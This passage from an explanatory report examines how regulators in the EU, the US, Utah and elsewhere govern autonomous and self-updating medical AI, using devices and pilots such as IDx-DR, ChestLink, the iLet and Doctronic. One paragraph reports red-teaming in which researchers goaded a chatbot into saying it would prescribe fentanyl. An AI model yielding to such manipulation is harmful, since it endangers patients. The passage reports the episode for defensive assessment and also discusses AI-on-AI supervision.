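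Article 43(4) is the main provision on updates. It requires a new *conformity assessment*, the check that a product meets the law before it goes on sale, when a high-risk system undergoes a *substantial modification*. The article exempts changes to a system that keeps learning if the maker determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. This resembles a PCCP, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. A maker can't be sure that a broad description such as "retraining on new patients" would be enough.

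Article 15(4) covers a problem that the FDA's guidance leaves out, feedback loops from biased outputs. Makers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate these loops or reduce them as far as possible, and must address any that remain. The article doesn't specify a method, so a maker could use methods such as independent labelling or withholding some alerts at random.

Medical devices must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has no equivalent of a PCCP. A change could therefore be exempt from a new assessment under the AI Act but still need one under device law. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the cost and paperwork of a new assessment often lead makers to sell a static model. The European Commission has proposed adding PCCPs to the regulation. These would help only with changes that a maker can predict when it applies for assessment,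 and makers of novel AI often can't predict them.

Most of the AI Act's duties for medical devices don't apply yet. Dennstädt and colleagues gave August 2026 as the date for high-risk systems, but the EU postponed it the month after their paper appeared. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The Commission's proposed device reform would stop the Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices. If it passes in that form, Articles 14 and 15 may never apply to these devices as written.

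### Britain and Japan

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published guiding principles for PCCPs with the FDA and Health Canada in 2023. Under the principles, planned changes should be clearly defined and verifiable. Section 515C gives companies in the United States a legal right to skip a new assessment, but the principles are not legislation and give no such right.

Japan changed its law before the United States. Since 2020, companies there have been able to get a plan for future changes confirmed, then make those changes by notifying the authorities rather than seeking a new approval. Japan is also more explicit about responsibility for decisions. Its health ministry stated in 2018 that a doctor who uses AI for diagnosis or treatment is still responsible for the final one.

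### What the rules forbid

None of these rules forbids an AI from learning from the patients it treats. An American company can collect data from hospitals that use its device, if it follows the rules on privacy and research, and can train as many new versions as it likes. It can release small changes without the regulator's approval. Before it releases a significant change, the regulator must have approved either the change itself, through a new application, or a plan that covers it.

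Approving a plan for updates is a weaker check than approving each update. The FDA reviews the method once, and after that the company collects the data, runs the test and decides whether the new version has passed. The company also decides whether a change is significant enough to need permission. It must keep records that the FDA can inspect, but a mistaken decision could affect patients before an inspector sees it. American law does not require independent review of each update.

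The rules still discourage learning, because locking a model is the cheapest way to comply. But they can't be the only reason that so few devices learn. American companies have had a legal way to let devices learn since 2022, and at least five in six newly authorised AI devices don't use it. Collecting reliable labels and running a fair test would cost money even if no regulator required them.

The hardest systems to fit into these rules are agents that save notes about their cases. The American test is whether a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, even if the model's parameters stay the same. If an agent were authorised as a device, a new note that altered its advice on drug doses could need permission. Yet the company couldn't list the notes in advance, because the agent would write them in response to patients it hadn't yet seen. A plan might limit which subjects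 the notes could cover and require the agent to pass a fixed set of tests before it used a new note. The FDA's guidance allows for such a plan but contains no example of one.

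## Authorised devices that act or adapt without a clinician

Regulators have already allowed a few devices to act on patients without a clinician reviewing each case, and some insulin pumps to adapt to their users. These devices show what regulators will accept in place of that review.

### A test for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Early treatment can save a patient's sight, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in April 2018, lets a primary care clinic test for the disease without an eye specialist. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency authorised in any field of medicine.

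A member of staff takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks whether the pictures are good enough, and another looks for signs of disease, such as small haemorrhages. If the system detects more than mild retinopathy, the patient goes to an eye care professional. Otherwise, the patient repeats the test in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). The system never chooses a treatment, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit to a specialist. A missed case is more serious, because the patient may wait a year for the next test.

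*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR on 900 people at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of eye imaging and received four hours of training. A specialist centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the system detected 173 of them, including all 16 with the most advanced form of the disease. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%.

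The target for sensitivity was 85%, but the trial did not show that the true figure was that high, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%. The company only had to show statistically that sensitivity was above 75%. An almost identical version had scored 97% on laboratory images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity in the trial partly to the less experienced photographers and the more demanding comparison, so the laboratory score would have been a poor basis for removing the reviewer.

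IDx, which makes the system, paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was a director and shareholder of the company. To limit the company's influence, a contractor locked the system before the trial began and kept the results from the company until the trial ended. The FDA's definition of this type of device, quoted in *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*, includes the phrase "an adaptive algorithm", but the system in the trial was locked.

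IDx-DR may also give no result. If the photographs are too poor, staff try again and then use drops to widen the pupils. In the trial, 33 people still got no result, and ten of them had the disease. Anyone without a result would need an examination by an eye specialist.

A narrow test can miss other diseases. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the system flagged only five of them. An eye doctor might have noticed the others. Someone who would otherwise have had no examination is no worse off, unless they take a negative result to mean their eyes are healthy.

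IDx has said that it accepts liability for the system's diagnostic errors when clinics use it as directed. This spares primary care doctors the blame for errors in images they never read. But the promise is one company's policy, not a general rule of law, and it may not help a patient whose clinic forgot to make the referral.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

The Lithuanian company Oxipit makes ChestLink, which reports a chest X-ray by itself only when it classifies the image as normal with high confidence. In March 2022, the software received the CE mark, which allows a product onto the European market.

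Oxipit's *ChestLink benefits in preventive health check automation* says that the software can report 26% of X-rays at a clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, and gives its sensitivity there as 99.9%, meaning that it leaves 99.9% of abnormal X-rays for a radiologist. Two studies on stored X-rays found lower figures. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) covers X-rays from four Danish hospitals. Its summary doesn't name the software, but AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* identifies it as ChestLink. *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues, 2022) covers X-rays from primary care patients in Oulu, Finland.

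| | Denmark | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays analysed | 1,529 | 9,579 |
| Share that were normal | 28% | 48% |
| Sensitivity | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Share of normal X-rays the software cleared | 28.0% | 36.4% |
| Normal X-rays cleared, as a share of all X-rays | 7.8% | 17.7% |
| Cleared X-rays that were in fact abnormal | 10 of 130 | 9 of 1,701 |

The last row matters most to a patient whose X-ray no radiologist will see. In Denmark, a sensitivity of 99.1% still meant that ten of the cleared X-rays, or one in 13, showed some abnormality. Only one of these was critical, and the team counted even minor changes as abnormal. Radiologists had done worse in their original reports, identifying 72.3% of abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of critical ones. However, the software missed so few partly because it left 72% of the normal X-rays for a radiologist.

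The Finnish team was more lenient about what counted as normal. The software cleared 156 X-rays that the original radiologist had reported as abnormal. Two radiologists on the team reviewed these and judged that 147 showed at most insignificant findings, such as healed rib fractures. The other nine counted as misses but were mild, including four slightly enlarged hearts. If all 156 had counted as misses, sensitivity would have been about 97%. One of the researchers worked for Oxipit, which also supplied the software that sorted the original reports.

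Hospitals introduce ChestLink in stages. According to MedImaging's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application reads chest X-rays without radiologist involvement*, Oxipit first runs it on a hospital's old X-rays to see which it could safely report. Radiologists and Oxipit's medical staff then check its reports on new patients, and it may report alone only after that. Some hospitals have not moved to the last stage. In a Norwegian pilot that Oxipit describes, ChestLink drafts reports for radiologists, and use without their review is a "future goal".

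Once radiologists stop reading the X-rays that the software clears as normal, the hospital loses its usual way of finding errors. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) suggest that radiologists re-read a random sample. Suppose the software clears 10,000 X-rays a year and one in 200 is abnormal. Re-reading 500 would turn up two or three errors. If the error rate doubled, the sample would contain about five, an increase that could easily be due to chance. A sample this small would reveal a sharp drop in accuracy but not a gradual decline.

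Nash and colleagues also point out that a normal X-ray doesn't mean the patient is healthy. A lifelong smoker who is coughing and losing weight may need a CT scan whatever the X-ray shows, so a clinician still has to decide what to do next. In Britain, ChestLink can't yet report alone, because the rules on medical radiation require a person to sign off every report.

### An insulin pump that adapts to its user

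People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too little insulin damages the body over years, and too much can make someone confused or unconscious the same day. Automated pumps now make many of the dosing decisions, but most need a doctor or user to enter settings first, such as how much insulin to give for each gram of carbohydrate. The iLet, made by Beta Bionics, needs only the user's weight to start.

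The summary that the FDA (2023) published when it cleared the iLet's dosing software that May explains how it works. A sensor worn on the body measures glucose, and every five minutes the software calculates a dose from the reading. It runs three algorithms in parallel:

- One sets the *basal* insulin, the background supply that the body needs even without food.
- Another adds correction doses when glucose is too high.
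- A third gives insulin for meals. The user announces breakfast, lunch or dinner and says whether it contains the usual amount of carbohydrate, more or less.

All three algorithms adapt to the user. If someone's glucose keeps rising too far after breakfast, an algorithm can give more insulin the next time they announce a usual breakfast. The same glucose reading may therefore lead to a different dose next month, which makes the iLet adaptive as well as autonomous. Nobody reviews the doses, and neither the user nor the doctor can change them. They can only choose a glucose target of 110, 120 or 130 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

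However much the software adapts, it can't exceed fixed limits.

| Type of dose | Limit |
|---|---|
| Basal insulin | 11.5 units an hour |
| Automatic correction based on the sensor | 3 units |
| Automatic correction based on a finger-prick test, when the sensor is offline | 6 units |
| Meal dose | 24 units |
| Any single dose on top of basal insulin | 30 units |

These limits would stop a gross error in an adult, but the summary gives the same ones for every user aged six or over. A meal dose of 24 units could be very dangerous for a small child, so a child's safety depends mostly on the software getting the dose right. Limits can also be too low. In the main trial, two children's glucose stayed high even though the pump was giving the maximum insulin allowed, and doctors prescribed extra.

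If the sensor stops working, the pump keeps delivering basal insulin based on the user's past needs and accepts finger-prick readings. According to the FDA's summary, people should use this mode for as short a time as possible. In the trial, sensor readings were missing for about a tenth of the time people were using the pump, so the mode is more than an emergency measure.

### What the iLet trial found

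*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 326 people aged 6 to 79 to the iLet or to their usual way of taking insulin. Everyone had a glucose sensor, and about 30% of the comparison group already used another partly automated pump. The main outcome was glycated haemoglobin, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past two or three months. The target in American guidelines is less than 7%.

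| | iLet (219 people) | Usual care (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Glycated haemoglobin at the start | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| Glycated haemoglobin after 13 weeks | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Time with glucose in the target range | 65% | 54% |
| Median time with glucose below 54 mg/dL | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Episodes of severe low blood sugar | 10 | 3 |
| Severe episodes per 100 person-years | 17.7 | 10.8 |

After adjustment, glycated haemoglobin was 0.5 percentage points lower with the iLet, and users spent 2.6 more hours a day in the target range. This is good evidence that a device can control glucose better than usual care without a clinician reviewing its doses.

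The evidence on severe low blood sugar, when a person needs someone else's help to recover, is much weaker. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, but there were so few episodes that the trial couldn't rule out a serious increase. By a rough calculation, the true rate with the iLet could be anywhere from half to six times the rate in usual care. Medicine Matters reports higher rates with the iLet in both adults (25.5 against 14.2) and children (10.4 against 7.3). Russell said that no device malfunction caused any of the episodes, ConsultantLive reports, but a pump that works as designed can still give too much insulin.

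The trial also recorded 214 episodes of high blood sugar with the iLet and two in the comparison group, mostly because the tube that carries insulin under the skin had failed. The comparison is misleading because the researchers didn't count failed tubes as adverse events in the other group. Still, better dosing software can't help when insulin doesn't reach the body. People using the iLet had more unscheduled visits, 64 compared with 12 in a group half the size, so they weren't managing entirely without clinicians.

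Nobody tested an iLet with its adaptation switched off, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from learning. The difference between the groups appeared within the first four weeks and stayed stable. Two of the researchers were employees and shareholders of Beta Bionics, which supplied the pumps.

*Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas*, an October 2025 meta-analysis of four randomised studies, reports similar reductions in glycated haemoglobin, of about 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points. Its evidence is limited because every study lasted 13 weeks and some may have included the same people. Russell and colleagues published separate papers on the adults and children in their trial. To learn how often severe episodes happen over several years, researchers would need to follow many more users in everyday life, along with similar people who use other pumps.

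### Why learning from one patient is easier to control

The FDA cleared the rules the software uses to adjust doses, but did not approve any individual user's doses. The trial tested those rules on 219 people whose pumps each adapted differently, so it tested the adaptation process itself, not just one version of a model.

If an insulin pump adapts badly to its user, only that person is affected, and the problem soon shows up in their glucose readings. A hospital model might instead make treatment decisions for 1,000 patients a day and learn from whether they survive for 30 days. If an update made that model worse, it would make decisions for 30,000 patients before the first complete results arrived.

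The pump is in a feedback loop too, since its doses change the readings it learns from. But it records every unit of insulin it gives, and the sensor measures glucose whether or not the dose was right. In the sepsis example, the hospital couldn't distinguish a patient the alert had saved from one who had never been in danger.

Fast feedback doesn't prevent every injury. The pump can stop giving insulin, but it can't remove what it has already given, which keeps working for hours. A sensor that reads too high could cause an overdose and also make the software overestimate how much insulin the user needs.

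A mistake in the dosing rules that all users share would still reach every updated pump. Beta Bionics applied for another clearance of the dosing software in July 2023, and the FDA (2023) granted it that September. A pump can revise its estimate of how much insulin its user needs without a new clearance.

### A language model that talks while fixed rules set the dose

UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, uses a language model to talk with patients about their diabetes treatment. The dose follows parameters that a physician set beforehand and isn't decided by the model. The physician therefore approves the parameters once instead of approving every dose change. This arrangement resembles the randomised trial in which people with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI.

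Separating the conversation from the calculation makes the system much easier to test, because an inspector can check what dose the rules give for every possible reading. But errors in the conversation can still cause harm. If a patient says their glucose is 115 and the model records 150, a correct rule may produce the wrong dose. Reading the number back to the patient would catch many of these mistakes. The model would also have to recognise when a patient mentions something the rules don't cover, such as vomiting or a recent fainting spell.

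The FDA has cleared UpDoc, which contains a language model, but reports in September 2026 stated that no regulated generative AI device was on the market. The reports are correct if the term covers only devices in which a generative model itself makes the diagnosis or chooses the treatment, because UpDoc uses fixed rules to set the dose. A cleared device may also not be on sale yet.

### How far these examples apply to the rest of medicine

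Each of these devices has a narrow task, and its results can be compared with a measurement or an agreed standard. Each also has a fallback. A specialist examines patients whose photographs IDx-DR can't analyse, a radiologist reads every X-ray that ChestLink doesn't clear, and the iLet can run for a while without its sensor.

The devices differ in how soon anyone would discover a mistake. The iLet's user may notice one within hours, but a patient with a false negative from IDx-DR may not find out until the next year's test. If ChestLink misses something, perhaps nobody will notice unless a radiologist happens to re-read the X-ray. There is more reason to lock the model and test it thoroughly before release when mistakes take longer to discover.

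Some other tasks are similar enough for the same approach to work. Renewing a routine prescription, which Utah is piloting, has a limited set of answers, and unusual cases can go to a doctor. Diagnosing chest pain is very different because the cause could be a strained muscle, a heart attack or a blood clot in the lung, and the AI has to work out which questions and tests would tell them apart. No single measurement shows soon afterwards whether it was right.

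A general diagnostic AI could also hand over to a doctor when it was unsure. This would work only if the AI recognised the cases it was likely to get wrong, which is harder than recognising a blurred photograph. For example, it might be most confident about a patient whose rare disease looks exactly like a common one.

Testing such an AI as thoroughly as IDx-DR was tested would also be far harder. Abràmoff and colleagues needed 900 volunteers to obtain 198 usable cases of one fairly common disease, even though they recruited some volunteers because their diabetes was poorly controlled. For a disease that affects one patient in 1,000, a trial would need about 198,000 patients to find as many cases, and a general AI would have to handle hundreds of such diseases.

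## Pilot programmes that reduce supervision

A pilot lets a regulator try an AI on patients before there is evidence as thorough as that from the IDx-DR trial. The regulator waives a rule for a limited time, and the company reports what happens. Utah became the first American state to do this for prescriptions when it let the health technology company Doctronic use an AI to renew them.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

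In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive state rules for companies that want to test AI. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. The agreement runs for 12 months, and the company may ask for one extension of up to 12 more.

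The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software compares this with records from Surescripts, a network that tracks the prescriptions pharmacies have filled. The patient then answers questions about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and whether the medicine is still working. The software may renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new drug or change a dose. It must pass unclear or complicated cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the price as $4 per renewal.

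The original list had 192 entries, from vitamin E to antidepressants and blood thinners. It left out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion was not strict, because the list included the diabetes drug metformin even though the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) mentions kidney tests as relevant to renewing it.

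Physicians' review shrinks in three stages:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends the renewal and a physician reviews it afterwards.
- From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The agreement requires review for only 250 patients in total. Becker's Hospital Review reported instead that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would have been 2,250 prescriptions across the nine classes on the list.

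The same article described the renewals as happening "without physician involvement", while Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) reported that people would oversee the early ones. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) confirmed Semafor's account in April 2026, stating that a physician was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. This was still true in the summer, when the pilot's stage was last reported. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*) that there were still "doctors in the loop". The state has agreed to let the AI act alone later, but all the published results come from a supervised system.

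### What 250 patients can prove

If physicians find no serious errors among the first 250 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. At a 1.2% error rate, an AI acting alone would make about 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals. If physicians also found none among the next 1,000 patients, the upper limit on the error rate would fall to about 0.24%, or 24 errors in 10,000 renewals.

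These limits apply to the mix of drugs that patients request. With 192 drugs on the list, 250 patients average little more than one per drug. If ten of them take a blood thinner and the AI makes no mistakes with them, its error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26%. The calculation also assumes that the physicians notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the overall limit doubles to 2.4%.

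Monthly sampling is a weak check on rare errors. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals a month and five are dangerous. A physician who reads a random 100 has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the five.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no numerical rule for moving to the next stage or stopping the pilot. The department says the AI must show consistent safety before the pilot advances, which leaves officials to decide what counts as consistent. The company must send monthly reports and disclose any harm it learns of, and the state can end the pilot at any time for any reason.

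Doctronic's proposal, which forms part of the agreement, also provides for using clinical outcomes to train the AI, so the system could learn from the pilot, as could the company and the state. But the agreement doesn't require physicians to repeat their reviews when the AI is updated. In the third stage, an updated version could reach patients after a physician had seen only a small sample of its decisions, or none. It is also unclear how training fits with a clause that forbids using patients' data for commercial purposes, since better training improves the company's product.

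### The first five months

The state published results in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% to a physician, who thought this was appropriate in 69% of them. For every 100 requests, that gives roughly these numbers:

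| What the AI did | Physicians agreed | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (72) | 66 | 6, because they wanted more information |
| Passed the case to a physician (28) | 19 | 9, because they thought the AI was too cautious |

Without a physician, about six patients in 100 would have received a renewal that a physician wanted to look into further, for example by checking a laboratory result. Some of these six renewals may not be errors, because physicians also disagree with each other. Human Progress quotes a summary in which at least one of two physicians agreed with 97% of the recommended renewals. If two physicians reviewed every case and the 91% agreement rate is an average over their reviews, both approved 85% of the renewals, they disagreed on 12%, and both objected to 3%.

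The results may overstate how well the AI performed. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who relied on information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a recent fall, for instance, the reviewer might not have known to ask about it either. The state has begun an independent review, which could help most if its physicians questioned some patients themselves.

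Earlier in the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in disagreements between its AI and its physicians as minor to moderate. This is reassuring about the supervised pilot, but physicians could still stop a bad renewal before the patient took the drug.

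There is little evidence yet on whether the pilot helps patients. The office had only anecdotes about benefits, such as service at any hour and in several languages, because it had scheduled most measurements of outcomes for later stages. In its memo, the office cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. But people also miss doses because they forget or can't afford the drug, so faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. The agreement provides for no comparison group, and the patients chose to use the service, so even if they take their medicines reliably, they might have done so without it.

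### Insurance and security

Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Insurance helps an injured patient only if the company is liable, and the company's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In its May memo, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals made under the pilot.

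The agreement preserves patients' right to sue. But Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't settled whether the company behind an AI is responsible in the way a signing doctor would be. A clinician's name can still appear on a renewal the AI authorised. The state has agreed not to discipline that clinician for relying on the AI, provided they had no direct contact with the patient.

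An outside firm also tried to make the system misbehave, a practice called *red teaming*, and found potential weaknesses when users tried to deceive it. The office judged that safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely and that fixed blocks would prevent the AI from supplying controlled substances. The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine* describes a related test in which researchers goaded a different Doctronic chatbot into saying it would prescribe fentanyl, a powerful opioid. Pavelle said no prescription could have followed because the system blocks requests for opioids.

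A fixed block is a good defence here because it works even when someone has fooled the language model. But it can't protect patients from unsafe renewals of drugs that are on the list. Someone who wants to keep taking a blood thinner could deny noticing any bleeding, and the AI would have no examination or blood test to check their answer against. People can lie to doctors too, but a doctor who sees the patient might notice bruises.

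### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members, it called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The board argued that renewing a prescription means deciding whether the drug, its dose and its side effects are still acceptable, and that patients who skip this step may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

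The department refused the next day, saying that a physician was reviewing every renewal. That review addresses the board's concern only in the first stage. The concern is most relevant later, when the AI would send renewals by itself.

Drug Topics (2026) quotes another objection, that unlike a pharmacist, the AI can't measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that a patient's own doctor gets no alert when Doctronic renews a prescription, and would have to look for the renewal in Surescripts' records.

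The office's memo considered the limits of pharmacy records, which show the drugs a patient collected but not laboratory results or a doctor's note stopping one of the drugs. The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record or have the patient speak to a clinician first. It instead recommended that the company encourage patients to provide their records or speak to a clinician, and record why they decline. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict rule might exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. Pharmacists in most states can also supply some emergency refills from dispensing records alone.

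The comparison with pharmacists is only partly convincing, because an emergency refill is a stopgap, which in Utah covers 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. The office concedes that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot deals with. It also cites the physician's review of every renewal as a reason not to require full records. That reason no longer applies in the second stage, so the office would need to reconsider whether to require full records before moving to that stage.

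The memo also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding checks for riskier drugs. Before renewing a blood thinner, the AI would ask about bleeding, recent painkiller use and planned operations, and would refer the case to a physician if any answer was worrying. The patient would also have to see a physician at about 90 days. By November the state had dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

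### Utah's newer pilots

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots. One lets an AI made by Nolla Health choose a new treatment as well as renew an old one. The AI examines a scan of the patient's face, scores the acne and picks one of eight creams or gels. The pilot's stages resemble those of Doctronic's but involve fewer patients.

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Physician reviews the prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
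| Physician reviews it afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Monthly sample after that | 5% to 10% | At least 10% |
| Highest error rate compatible with no errors in the first stage | 1.2% | 3% |
| Highest error rate compatible with no errors in the first two stages | 0.24% | 0.6% |

The weaker evidence is easier to accept for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. A 3% rate of choosing the wrong cream would be tolerable, but a 1.2% rate of dangerous mistakes with blood thinners would not.

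Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the other two pilots. August AI will renew prescriptions for stable adults, after checking for drug interactions and suicidal thoughts. Expect Fitness will use patients' answers to a questionnaire to assign a diagnosis and draft exercises for pelvic floor problems. Licensed professionals will review the output of both at first.

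The state seems to have learned from the dispute over Doctronic. Nolla met with the licensing board before receiving approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. August AI and Expect Fitness need written permission before they reduce human oversight. Stevens (2026) also reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that outsiders will evaluate the pilots. These evaluators could supply the comparison that Doctronic's pilot lacks if they also followed similar patients who got their prescriptions in the usual way.

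### TEMPO and devices without premarket authorisation

Utah can waive only its own rules. In December 2025 the FDA announced a federal pilot called TEMPO, for digital devices that help people manage chronic conditions. Mondaq's *FDA Drives Digital Health Forward With Pilot Program for Chronic Condition Devices* lists the requirements a company may ask the FDA not to enforce:

- authorisation before the device goes on sale
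- the rules for testing an unauthorised device on patients
- the FDA's regulations on informed consent and review by an ethics board.

In return for this enforcement discretion, the company gives the FDA data it collects on how patients fare with the device. The consent waiver is awkward because collecting data from patients to find out whether an unauthorised device works looks a lot like research. Sparrow and colleagues argue that patients in such projects should have the protections these regulations provide. A company can still ask for consent, and the FDA can refuse to waive the requirement.

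The FDA expects to choose about ten companies for its TEMPO pilot in each of four areas, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA's TEMPO Pilot Speeds Up Safe Digital Health Device Access*. Two areas cover earlier and later stages of heart, kidney and metabolic disease. The other two are chronic muscle and joint pain, and depression or anxiety. All the devices must be for treatment that a clinician supervises, so TEMPO relaxes the FDA's check on the product but leaves the clinician responsible for the patient.

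The first participant, announced on 22 July 2026, was Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors. MedTech Dive reports that the company plans an AI-based programme to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes. Three more companies had joined by 21 August, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. One of them, Limbic, is developing an AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment for depression and anxiety. A clinician could hardly approve each sentence before the agent speaks it, so supervision would probably mean a human on the loop.

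These products need different kinds of evidence. Dexcom could check its screening against ordinary blood tests, which show whether each person has diabetes, so it wouldn't need a comparison group. Depression often improves with time, so Limbic could find that most users felt better after three months even if its agent did nothing. To learn whether the agent helped, the company would need to compare users with similar patients who didn't use it.

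TEMPO is designed to help companies and the FDA learn about a device. Whether the device itself also learns depends on its design. The FDA authorises a PCCP together with the device it covers, so a PCCP can't govern updates to a device that was never authorised. The agency would have to control those updates through the terms of the pilot. It has asked companies to propose interim reports, for example every six months, on injuries, new risks and progress. A company could release several versions between two reports, so the data would need to show which version each patient had used.

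### Medicare's payments for results

TEMPO devices are meant for use with ACCESS, a payment model run by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Duane Morris' *FDA Launches TEMPO Pilot* explains that ACCESS pays for improvement in patients' chronic conditions. Paying for visits rewards a clinic for its clinicians' time. If paid for results instead, a clinic could earn as much by controlling a patient's blood pressure with software and ten minutes of a nurse's time as with an hour of a doctor's. ACCESS could therefore make it profitable to reduce supervision, though it doesn't require clinics to do so.

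Paying for results also doesn't prove that the care caused them. Suppose a patient's systolic blood pressure averages 145 but varies from day to day, and the patient joins a programme after a reading of 155. The next reading will probably be closer to 145, so the patient will seem to have improved by about ten points even without treatment. A comparison group would show this, because its readings would fall too.

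A clinic could also do well on the measured result while causing harm that the payment formula leaves out. An AI that raised doses aggressively might bring more patients' blood pressure under control but make a few of them faint. If Medicare paid only for the lower readings, the fainting would not reduce the clinic's payment. The clinic would have a reason to keep a clinician watching for such harms only if injuries reduced its income or exposed it to lawsuits.

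### An AI that answers calls about heart attacks

The federal government also wants to pay for AI that handles more dangerous decisions. Through a research programme called ADVOCATE, it plans to award more than $50 million to developers of conversational AI that can provide cardiovascular care. The Spokesman-Review gives the example of a chatbot that answers when someone rings with symptoms of a heart attack. Doctronic, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several universities are supporting the programme.

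An AI could help a great deal here by answering at once when no nurse is free, but the harm from a mistake is immediate. In Utah, a physician who reviews a bad prescription renewal the next day may still reach the patient in time, but telling someone with a heart attack to rest at home may kill them within the hour. So the second stage of Utah's model, in which physicians review decisions afterwards, would be a poor fit.

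Developers could have a second AI check the first one during the call. Doctronic's proposal for Utah already has a language model review every patient's conversation. Such a supervisor could follow thousands of calls at once, but its value depends on whether its mistakes differ from the first AI's. Suppose the first AI misses ten heart attacks in 1,000. A supervisor that catches 90% of the misses leaves one. If neither AI can recognise five of the ten, perhaps because they use the same underlying model, the supervisor can catch at most the other five.

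Wachter, quoted in The Spokesman-Review, says pilots such as Utah's will provide valuable data, but he expects that people will eventually trust an AI more than it deserves and that some patients will probably die. Researchers could test a cardiovascular agent more safely through shadow deployment on calls that nurses answer. They would also have to follow up the callers whom both the nurse and the AI would keep at home, because a heart attack that both missed might otherwise never appear in the results.

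## Proposals for supervising a system that keeps changing

A company that updates a clinical AI every month can't repeat a trial like IDx-DR's each time, and clinicians can't check every output of a system that serves millions of people. Proposed alternatives are to review only some of the system's decisions, control the data it learns from, or test each new version and release it gradually.

### The FDA's discussion paper

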